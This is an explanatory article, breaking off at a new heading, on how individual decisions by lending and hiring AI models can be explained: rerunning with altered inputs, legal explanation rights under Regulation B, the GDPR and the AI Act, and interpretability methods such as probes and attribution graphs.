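The main reason is existing debt under the first method and length of credit history under the second. Both methods are acceptable, so two lenders with the same formula could give the same applicant different main reasons.

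These shortfalls are attribution scores with the sign reversed and the average applicant as the baseline. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one can calculate SHAP scores and report the inputs with the most negative scores. The interpretation doesn't mention SHAP, but it allows any method that produces results substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes.

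A notice that lists only the largest shortfalls can omit a factor that changed the outcome of a close case. If an applicant misses the pass mark by one point, a factor that lowered the score by two points was enough to cause the refusal, but the notice might list only the factors that lowered it by eight and five. A small bias against a group could therefore cause refusals without ever appearing among the principal reasons.

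The requirement to give reasons remains in force in late 2026. The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on the requirement, but that doesn't change the regulation. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered how the requirement applies to decisions based on complex algorithms, and a 2023 circular covered the use of sample forms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

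Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a later rule has expressly excluded disparate impact from the regulation since July 21, 2026. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Cooley lists no change to the requirement to give reasons. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court on October 29 to stop all three changes.

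Currently, a refused applicant can still learn that length of residence counted, but can't use Regulation B to challenge that factor merely because it excludes one group more often. Bank supervisors are still concerned about proxies. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions.

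Colorado will soon require banks to provide more than a list of reasons. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant will be able to spot a wrong income figure, but the data alone won't show how much it affected the decision.

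## Explaining one output by changing its inputs

A lender can find out how much a wrong income figure affected a model's decision by correcting the figure and running the application again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the mistake caused the refusal. The lender can't run this test on a loan officer, who remembers the first decision. With a language model, the second run needs a new session, because otherwise the first answer stays in the model's input and can affect the second.

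Paired tests make the same kind of comparison over thousands of cases to look for bias, whereas here the auditor wants to explain one decision about a real applicant.

### What a reversal shows

If an auditor changes only one detail of an application and the decision reverses, the applicant would have got a different result without that detail, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the auditor uses the version and instructions that produced the original decision.

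A detail may have played a part in a decision even if changing it leaves the decision the same. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has a long career break or a test mark below 40, and an applicant has both. The applicant is still rejected if an auditor removes only the break or raises only the mark, but is selected if the auditor does both. An auditor who tried only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither detail mattered.

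It can also be hard to change only one thing. To remove a two-year career break from a résumé, the auditor has to fill the gap with a job, which adds two years' experience, or move the earlier dates forward, which makes the applicant look younger. If the decision reverses, the extra experience or the apparent age may be the reason.

If changing the applicant's name reverses the decision, then the decision depended on the name in this case. Bias is systematic, so one reversal isn't enough to show it. The model might react to that particular name, or it might favour the applicant's group just as often in other cases.

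### When the model's answers vary

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can reject an application on one run and approve it on the next. Suppose a model approves a particular application half the time, and the applicant happened to get a rejection. If an auditor reruns the application with a different name, the model will approve it half the time even if names make no difference. If the new name raises the probability of approval to 55%, the auditor will see a reversal only slightly more often. A single reversal is therefore almost no evidence that the name mattered.

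The auditor has to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates. The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval probabilities. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 50% and 55%, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs per version.

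| Approval probabilities | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 380 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

A firm could afford a few thousand runs for one disputed decision, but probably not for every rejection.

Chance affects a model's answers most in close cases. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to predict from people's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. They worded the request in 50 ways and used a temperature that let chance affect the answers. The predictions were stable except in a narrow band where the model switched from no to yes. The task was very simple, and a decision based on a whole résumé could vary more.

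Even exact probabilities don't show whether the applicant's name changed the decision in the original run. Suppose the model approves the application 50% of the time under the applicant's own name and 55% under another. In 100 runs with each name, the applicant's own name produces 50 rejections on average and the other produces 45. If the other name never turns an approval into a rejection, it prevents 5 of the 50 rejections, so there is a 10% chance that this rejected applicant would have been approved under the other name. If it sometimes does, the chance is higher. The same problem arises with selection rates for groups.

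Like any retest, this one needs the original model version, instructions and settings. The firm must also have kept the application exactly as the model received it and, if the model ranked several applicants together, the other applications in their original order. A rerun on a newer version shows what that version would do, which may differ from what the original did.

### What counts as changing someone's race

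A name is only one signal of race, and courts have asked the broader question of whether an employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if "everything else had been the same" (*Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in the online magazine Phenomenal World, 2019). According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), field experiments with fictitious applicants popularised this causal idea of discrimination, which also appears in US law and in mathematical definitions of fairness for algorithms.

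When an auditor changes an applicant's race and keeps everything else the same, it isn't clear what "everything else" covers. Suppose a Black applicant went to a historically Black college and lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. If the auditor changes only the name, the new application describes a rather unusual white applicant. If the auditor also changes the college and the address, the applications differ in education, which an employer may legitimately consider. The model might reject the first version and accept the second, and the auditor can't find out by running it again which version is the same person with a different race.

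Many critics have argued that nobody can manipulate a person's race, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if it changed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, goes further and argues that the causal model of discrimination is itself wrong. On this view, discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. A causal comparison therefore can't identify discrimination. Identifying it requires an account of the social meanings and practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

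This challenges the usual practice of measuring a difference first and then asking whether it is unfair. Auditors can still measure a bias that way, but if Kohler-Hausmann is right, they can't call it discrimination without making the moral argument.

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed getting around the manipulation problem by studying the effect of changing a decision-maker's perception of someone's race, which an experimenter can do by changing the person's name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among causal inference researchers, who commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. If the two are equivalent, such studies could establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

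In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a bundle of components, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can change separately. An auditor who follows them would report that changing an applicant's name, or their college, changed the decision, without claiming to have changed their race.

Changing the inputs seems the most useful way to explain a single decision, because the auditor can say exactly what was changed. If a model reliably rejects an applicant but accepts an identical application under a white-sounding name, few people would defend the rejection, whatever their theory of discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann's objection matters more when changing the name has no effect. A model that ignores names but marks down applicants from historically Black colleges would pass the test, and running it more times can't settle whether marking them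 down is racial discrimination.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to an approval, which an applicant may care about more than whether a particular detail mattered. Producing one doesn't require understanding the model's internals. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. They discuss using them to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result in future.

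Finding a counterfactual explanation is an optimisation problem. If *x* is the original application and *f* is the model, the task is to find the altered application *x*′ that solves

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *d* measures the distance between the two applications. Without it, the answer could be true but useless, such as telling someone that the lender would have approved a millionaire with no debts.

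Suppose a lender gives 1 point for each $1,000 of income, subtracts 2 points for each $1,000 of card debt, and approves anyone with at least 30 points. An applicant with $40,000 of income and $10,000 of debt gets 40 − 20 = 20 points, so the lender refuses the loan. To compare changes in income with changes in debt, the lender divides each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants, say $20,000 for income and $10,000 for debt, and adds up the results.

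| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 50 − 20 = 30 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| $5,000 less debt | 40 − 10 = 30 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Either change would get the loan approved, and both are at the minimum distance. So are mixtures of the two, such as $5,000 more income and $2,500 less debt. The tie depends on how the lender measures distance. If the typical spread of debt were $8,000, paying off $5,000 would have a distance of 0.625, and raising income alone would be the smallest change. If the lender squared each change before adding, the mixture would be the smallest, at 0.125 compared with 0.25 for either single change.

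The choice matters to the applicant, who may have enough savings to pay off $5,000 of debt this week but no prospect of a 25% pay rise. If the lender mentions only income, this applicant may give up on a loan they could have got by paying off the debt.

The lender can also choose an answer that conceals a proxy. Suppose the pass mark is only 20, but the model takes off 10 points for the applicant's postcode. The applicant is still 10 points short, so both answers in the table are still correct. However, the lender would also have approved the same person at a different address. If it reports only the debt, its explanation is true, but the applicant never learns that the postcode counted. Giving several counterfactuals would help, as long as the lender doesn't choose which ones to leave out.

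### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

An employer could ask a language model which changes to the input would have changed the model's decision, instead of searching for them itself. Mayne and colleagues tested how well this works with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease.

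Each task had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could run a model on every possible combination, such as the 1,920 combinations of age and education in the income task. They therefore knew exactly which changes would reverse each prediction and which of those changes was the smallest.

When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. In 46% of cases, o3 answered the question of how to make a house worth more than $1.5 million by suggesting the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one that was too small. In the income task, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

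For o3, every suggestion worked under the first request, compared with about 40% under the second. In this table, the overshoot is the unnecessary part of the change, as a share of the largest possible distance in the dataset, averaged over the suggestions that worked:

| Task | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change | Exactly right, any change | Exactly right, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
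| Income | 16% | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| House price | 42% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 0% | 18% |

Either mistake would be a problem in lending. An applicant told that $40,000 more income would be enough may give up, while one told that $1,000 would be enough may earn it and be refused again.

When the researchers tested o3 separately, it always picked the nearest of four options, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain its failures. They also read 30 reasoning texts by another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and found that it never tried to predict its own answers and wrote as if some other model were making the prediction. Instructing it to predict its own behaviour raised the share of suggestions that worked only from 21% to 23%.

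A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, is more encouraging about large models. It covers ten models of different sizes from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, edited it to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited version. Larger models tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success rate, and their edits fell more often on the words that people had marked as important.

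When the researchers told the models to identify the key words before editing, the edits became smaller and matched people's judgements more closely, but they reversed the model's own decision less often. The edits were therefore less accurate as explanations, though a reader who checked only whether they sounded sensible would have preferred them.

The two studies disagree about whether more capable models do better. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability, perhaps partly because their models were all fairly large, while the later study included models with only about a billion weights. Turning a bad film review into a good one is also an easier task, and with ordinary text the researchers couldn't establish the smallest successful edit. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, so the failure rates may be out of date. An auditor doesn't have to trust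 the model's answer, because running the edited application shows whether the suggested change works.

### A refused phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Its examples include recruitment without human involvement and automatic refusals of online credit. People affected by such decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

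A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as not creditworthy. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. But the information it gave CK indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that CK should get the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after, to check that the agency had applied the formula consistently.

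The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets CK understand which personal data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm can't avoid the duty by saying its system is complicated. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable one CK received, the agency must explain the difference too. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

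The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court presented it as an acceptable option, not a requirement. It also left open which changes a firm should report, including whether a lender could mention income and omit the postcode. Since the explanation must describe what the firm actually did, a firm would take a risk by passing on a language model's untested account of itself.

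A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Disclosure to a court could help with checking explanations, because the court's expert could rerun a case with different data without showing the applicant the formula.

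### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers fully automated decisions, but many employers have a recruiter make the final decision after seeing a model's score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*) applies to decisions an organisation bases on an AI system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, including employment, education and access to essential services. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

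For these mixed decisions, a rerun explains only part of the result. It can show that the applicant's score would have risen from 55 to 65 without a career break, but not whether the recruiter would then have offered an interview. The applicant still depends on the recruiter's account for that.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR right overshadows it.

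Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The list of exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't include the chapter containing Article 86.

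Applicants may not be able to use the right yet, because the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole act, including Article 86. A private employer using a screening system today could therefore argue that it owes rejected applicants no explanation under that article, either now or after December 2027, unless the system's design changes significantly.

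## Explaining one output from inside the model

Changing one detail in an application and rerunning the model shows whether that detail affected the decision, but not how the model used it. In a hypothetical case, a language model screening applications for a software job rejects one that gives no name but mentions captaining a women's rowing team. An auditor changes "women's" to "men's" and the model accepts the application, so the decision depended on that word. The model may have inferred that the applicant was a woman and counted this against her, or it may have responded to something else about the phrase, such as how rarely it appears in software engineers' applications.

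To distinguish these possibilities, the auditor has to examine the model's activations. This requires white-box access, which an employer who rents a model usually doesn't have.

### Testing what the activations contain

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations. In the invented case, the auditor runs the model on 2,000 other applications from people whose sex is on record and saves the activations *h* at one layer. The probe then computes

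*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *p* is the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose the probe is right about 95% of applications it hasn't seen, and gives a probability of 97% for the rejected applicant. The auditor now knows that the activations carry information about sex. This is hardly surprising when the application contains the word "women's", and the model may not use the information at all.

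A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) compares this with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number.

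Méloux and colleagues trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers 100 times and trained new probes. No layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. A random network scrambles its input but still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with positive reviews.

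When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions. Much of the information in the other layers was already available from the words. An auditor who can detect applicants' sex from a hiring model's activations should make the same comparison, to see whether sex is any easier to detect from the trained model than from the words alone.

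### Changing the activations

Ablation can show whether the information affects the decision. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the auditor can remove it by replacing *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

and letting the model finish its computation. (Engineers also use this kind of edit to try to reduce a bias.) Suppose this raises the probability of acceptance from 42% to 54%, while removing random directions hardly changes it. Something along that direction then counted against this applicant.

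The output may have depended on something other than the applicant's sex. If the women among the 2,000 applicants were more likely than the men to have arts degrees, the probe will have learned partly to detect arts degrees, and the edit will have removed some of that information too.

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The auditor runs the model on the "men's" version, saves its activations at one layer and one word, and inserts them at the same place in a run on the original version. If the model now accepts the application, activations at that point can carry enough of the difference between the versions to change the decision. Repeating this at other layers and words shows roughly where the effect travels, but not what the model computes along the way.

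Ablation and patching can both mislead. Méloux and colleagues describe a "hydra effect", in which researchers remove a part that matters and the output stays the same because other parts compensate. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the information. Patching can change the output by activating a pathway that the model wasn't using.

### Building a replacement model

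Probes test a guess the auditor already has. An attribution graph is an attempt to trace the model's steps from input to output without guessing them in advance.

A single neuron, one of the small computing elements in each layer of the network, often responds to many unrelated things, so neurons make poor units for such a graph. Researchers instead train a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features, drawn from millions of possible ones. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a legal phrase. People usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

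In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used features to build graphs. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers called multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word. The researchers trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the perceptrons' outputs using features, then replaced the perceptrons with it to produce a replacement model.

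The replacement imitates the original model only roughly. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next word as the original in only half of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement for each prompt they study. They add error terms, which are the differences between the original perceptrons' outputs and the transcoder's. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and hold them fixed.

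The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that one input, because the error terms differ for every input. The adjustment guarantees this match, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

### One step in a graph

In an attribution graph, each feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose the graph for the rejected application includes a feature that someone has labelled "weak technical background", which makes the word "reject" more likely. Its inputs might be:

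| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "History degree" feature | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| "Women's organisation" feature | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

The auditor now has a much more specific hypothesis than the probe or the patch provided. The mention of a women's team supplied about a quarter of the signal that the applicant lacked technical skills, and that signal then favoured rejection. Another 28% of the signal came from error terms, which nobody can interpret and which may or may not contain more information about sex.

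The labels given to features are also uncertain. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds two numbers, they could check every feature against every possible sum, and found that they had mislabelled many of the features. One that they thought represented sums ending in 5 responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature like "weak technical background" against every possible input.

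A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. They estimate how much each feature influences the output along all paths, then discard the least influential features. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. But pruning may remove a small contribution that can change the outcome of a close decision.

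A graph describes the replacement model, so the auditor has to test it on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

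In the hiring case, the auditor would suppress the "women's organisation" feature and check whether "weak technical background" became less active and rejection less likely. If both happened, that would be good evidence that the first feature contributes to rejection by activating the second. The auditor still wouldn't know how much the first feature affects the decision in other ways, or whether it responds to women in general or only to women's organisations.

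### A satisfying picture for a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They published the successes, which they describe as a biased sample. A trained person could usually understand a good graph within one or two hours, but testing it could take longer.

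A method that succeeds one time in four is respectable for research into how models work, but it is much less useful to a rejected applicant, who needs an explanation of one particular decision and can't choose another that is easier to explain.

One of the method's failures is that its graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one word and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose option B because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. A model choosing between applicants A, B and C has a similar task, so its graph could have the same gap.

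Error terms can also dominate parts of a graph. For a request that disguised its purpose with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss decisions that depend on something being absent. If the model rejected someone because a feature for leadership stayed inactive, the graph wouldn't normally include that feature.

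Even when a graph looks clear, the replacement model may behave differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and found that the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer.

### Progress since 2025

Researchers have worked most directly on the attention problem. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for tracing why each attention head, a unit within an attention layer, draws on particular words. In May 2026 Anthropic was still building basic tools for this work, such as the interactive viewer described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026).

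Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of error terms. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, averaged so that influential nodes count for more. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's words to the output without involving an error term.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder. The best design has a completeness score of 0.90 but a replacement score of 0.62, which means that error terms were still involved in 38% of the influence on the output. The replacement score is much lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 90% of the input is explained at each of five successive steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, is explained from end to end.

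Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand. *ADAG* (2026) reduces this labour by grouping and describing them automatically. It also uses the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, which avoids the transcoder's errors but brings back the problem of neurons that respond to unrelated things.

### Describing activations in words

Some newer tools skip the graph and turn activations directly into text. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor could give such a model the activations from the rejected application and ask whether the applicant was a woman.

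*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a question. One copy of the model describes an activation in English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

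The descriptions include traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies them, so this method could alert an auditor to something nobody had thought to test. It has already helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that these users were native Russian speakers, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

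The descriptions are often wrong in their details. They might mention a particular king when the text referred only to a dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read them for general themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring words.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true, just as an address can identify a house without describing it. The reconstruction goal doesn't even require readable English. The descriptions stay readable because training begins with ordinary summaries and penalises the model for drifting too far from that style.

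Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are connected to what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

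That is causal evidence, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it doesn't establish what the activation means. If an activation in the hiring model were described as "the applicant is a woman", and editing that description changed the decision, the activation might still represent only the presence of the word "women's".

If an oracle's description doesn't mention sex, the activations may still contain information about it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots of this kind, in which an oracle fails to report a particular concept.

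### Several explanations for the same output

Even perfect measurements may fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a very small network, and their example can be applied to hiring. Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, each switch on when an application describes a woman, and the model lowers the score if either is on.

Researchers often test an explanation of one output by switching off every part of the model it leaves out and checking that the output stays the same. Suppose two parts, A and B, can each lower a woman's score on their own. "Only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" would then all pass the test. Preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't help to choose between A and B, since they are interchangeable. An engineer who accepted "only A matters" and disabled A would find that the model still lowered women's scores, because B was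 still active.

Forcing one part on when the application describes a man separates the three:

| | Woman | Man | Man, A forced on | Man, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model | Lower score | No change | Lower score | Lower score |
| Only A matters | Lower score | No change | Lower score | No change |
| Only B matters | Lower score | No change | No change | Lower score |
| Both matter | Lower score | No change | Lower score | Lower score |

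Only the last explanation matches the model in every column. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which parts duplicate each other or which interventions would reveal the duplication. Exhaustive searches of small networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for finding features, have also produced sensible-looking features from networks with random weights.

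Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should also report how much error remains in the best explanation and how much that explanation varies with the data and the settings. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

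They should also run the same analysis on networks that lack the mechanism, such as ones with random weights. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a good result by chance is roughly

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks scores as well, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5%. Many of these checks take little compute even for large models, because they reuse saved activations or need only one more run.

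Beating a random network is a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of competing explanations. Some researchers expect better methods to solve it. Others believe that each network implements one true algorithm, which careful work will find. Méloux and colleagues reply that those researchers, too, need evidence that rules out the alternatives. For one rejected applicant, following their advice might mean reporting that two accounts fit, one involving sex and one not, which would be honest but might not settle a dispute.

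### Models built to be interpretable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, such as a borrower's payment history.

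The earlier hiring formula, which gives points for experience and test marks, is a model of this kind. Many employers could probably use one, but it can't process a cover letter, and Rudin's point about accuracy is harder to apply to free text.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to build a language model that is interpretable by design. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights. Just before it chooses its words, its activations pass through a layer of concepts with human-readable names. Madsen and colleagues compiled more than 33,000 of these concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The score for each possible word is then an exact sum:

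score = contributions of the named concepts + everything else

The second part is necessary because no list of concepts covers everything in a text. An auditor can read how much each named concept contributed to the output "reject", and can weaken a concept and see what changes. This doesn't use a replacement model, because the concepts are part of the original model's computation.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's weights. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in other ways.

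Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer's effect on training more directly by training smaller models with and without it. The layer made training slightly less efficient, and the loss of efficiency stayed about the same as computing power increased roughly a thousandfold. The larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more. These results weaken the common assumption that a capable language model has to be opaque, though nobody has yet shown that the trend holds at the size of the leading models.

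It is still an open question whether the named concepts faithfully explain a decision. The sum is exact, but it covers only the last step. An ordinary neural network computes how active each concept is, and information about sex could reach the output through the unnamed part or through a concept with a neutral name. In the rowing case, the auditor could read exactly how much "lacks technical experience" contributed to the rejection. Steerling-8B can also score the words of the application, which might show that "women's" mattered. The auditor would still need to probe and patch the underlying network to learn why a women's rowing team made the applicant look less technical.

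## Correcting a bias in people and in models

The second part of the common claim is that people can correct their biases while opaque models can't. Few people look for their own biases, because of the bias blind spot, so a fairer test is what they do after someone else has measured a bias and told them about it. The best-known case comes from professional basketball.

### Referees who became front-page news

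In the National Basketball Association (NBA), the American men's league, three referees call the fouls in each game. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers compared the fouls that the same players received from crews of different races. It didn't matter whether Black and white players foul at different rates, only whether the difference changed with the referees. In May 2007 the study reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, then examined the seasons on either side of the publicity:

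| Seasons | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from a crew of the other race | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after it) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

For a player who averages 36 minutes a game, 0.23 extra fouls per 48 minutes is about one extra foul every six games. A referee could hardly have noticed a difference that small on the court. Researchers found it by counting fouls over many seasons.

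The bias seems to vanish, but the estimates are imprecise. The drop of 0.230 has a standard error of 0.130, so chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 8% of the time.

Pope and colleagues also looked for signs that the league had fixed the problem itself. Of 66 regular referees, 11 left or worked far fewer games after 2007, but they had been no more biased than the rest. The 12 newcomers were no less biased than their colleagues. The share of mixed-race crews rose in the first season after the publicity, as it had the season before, but then declined slowly. The researchers therefore doubt that a change in crews explains the result. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed the referees' training or incentives. In 2014 Pope and colleagues concluded that individual referees had most likely changed how they made decisions.

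The later journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious. It lists two other possible explanations, that players adjusted to the news or that the institution put pressure on referees. If players became more careful in front of certain crews, the referees may not have corrected anything.

### Overcorrection in the women's league

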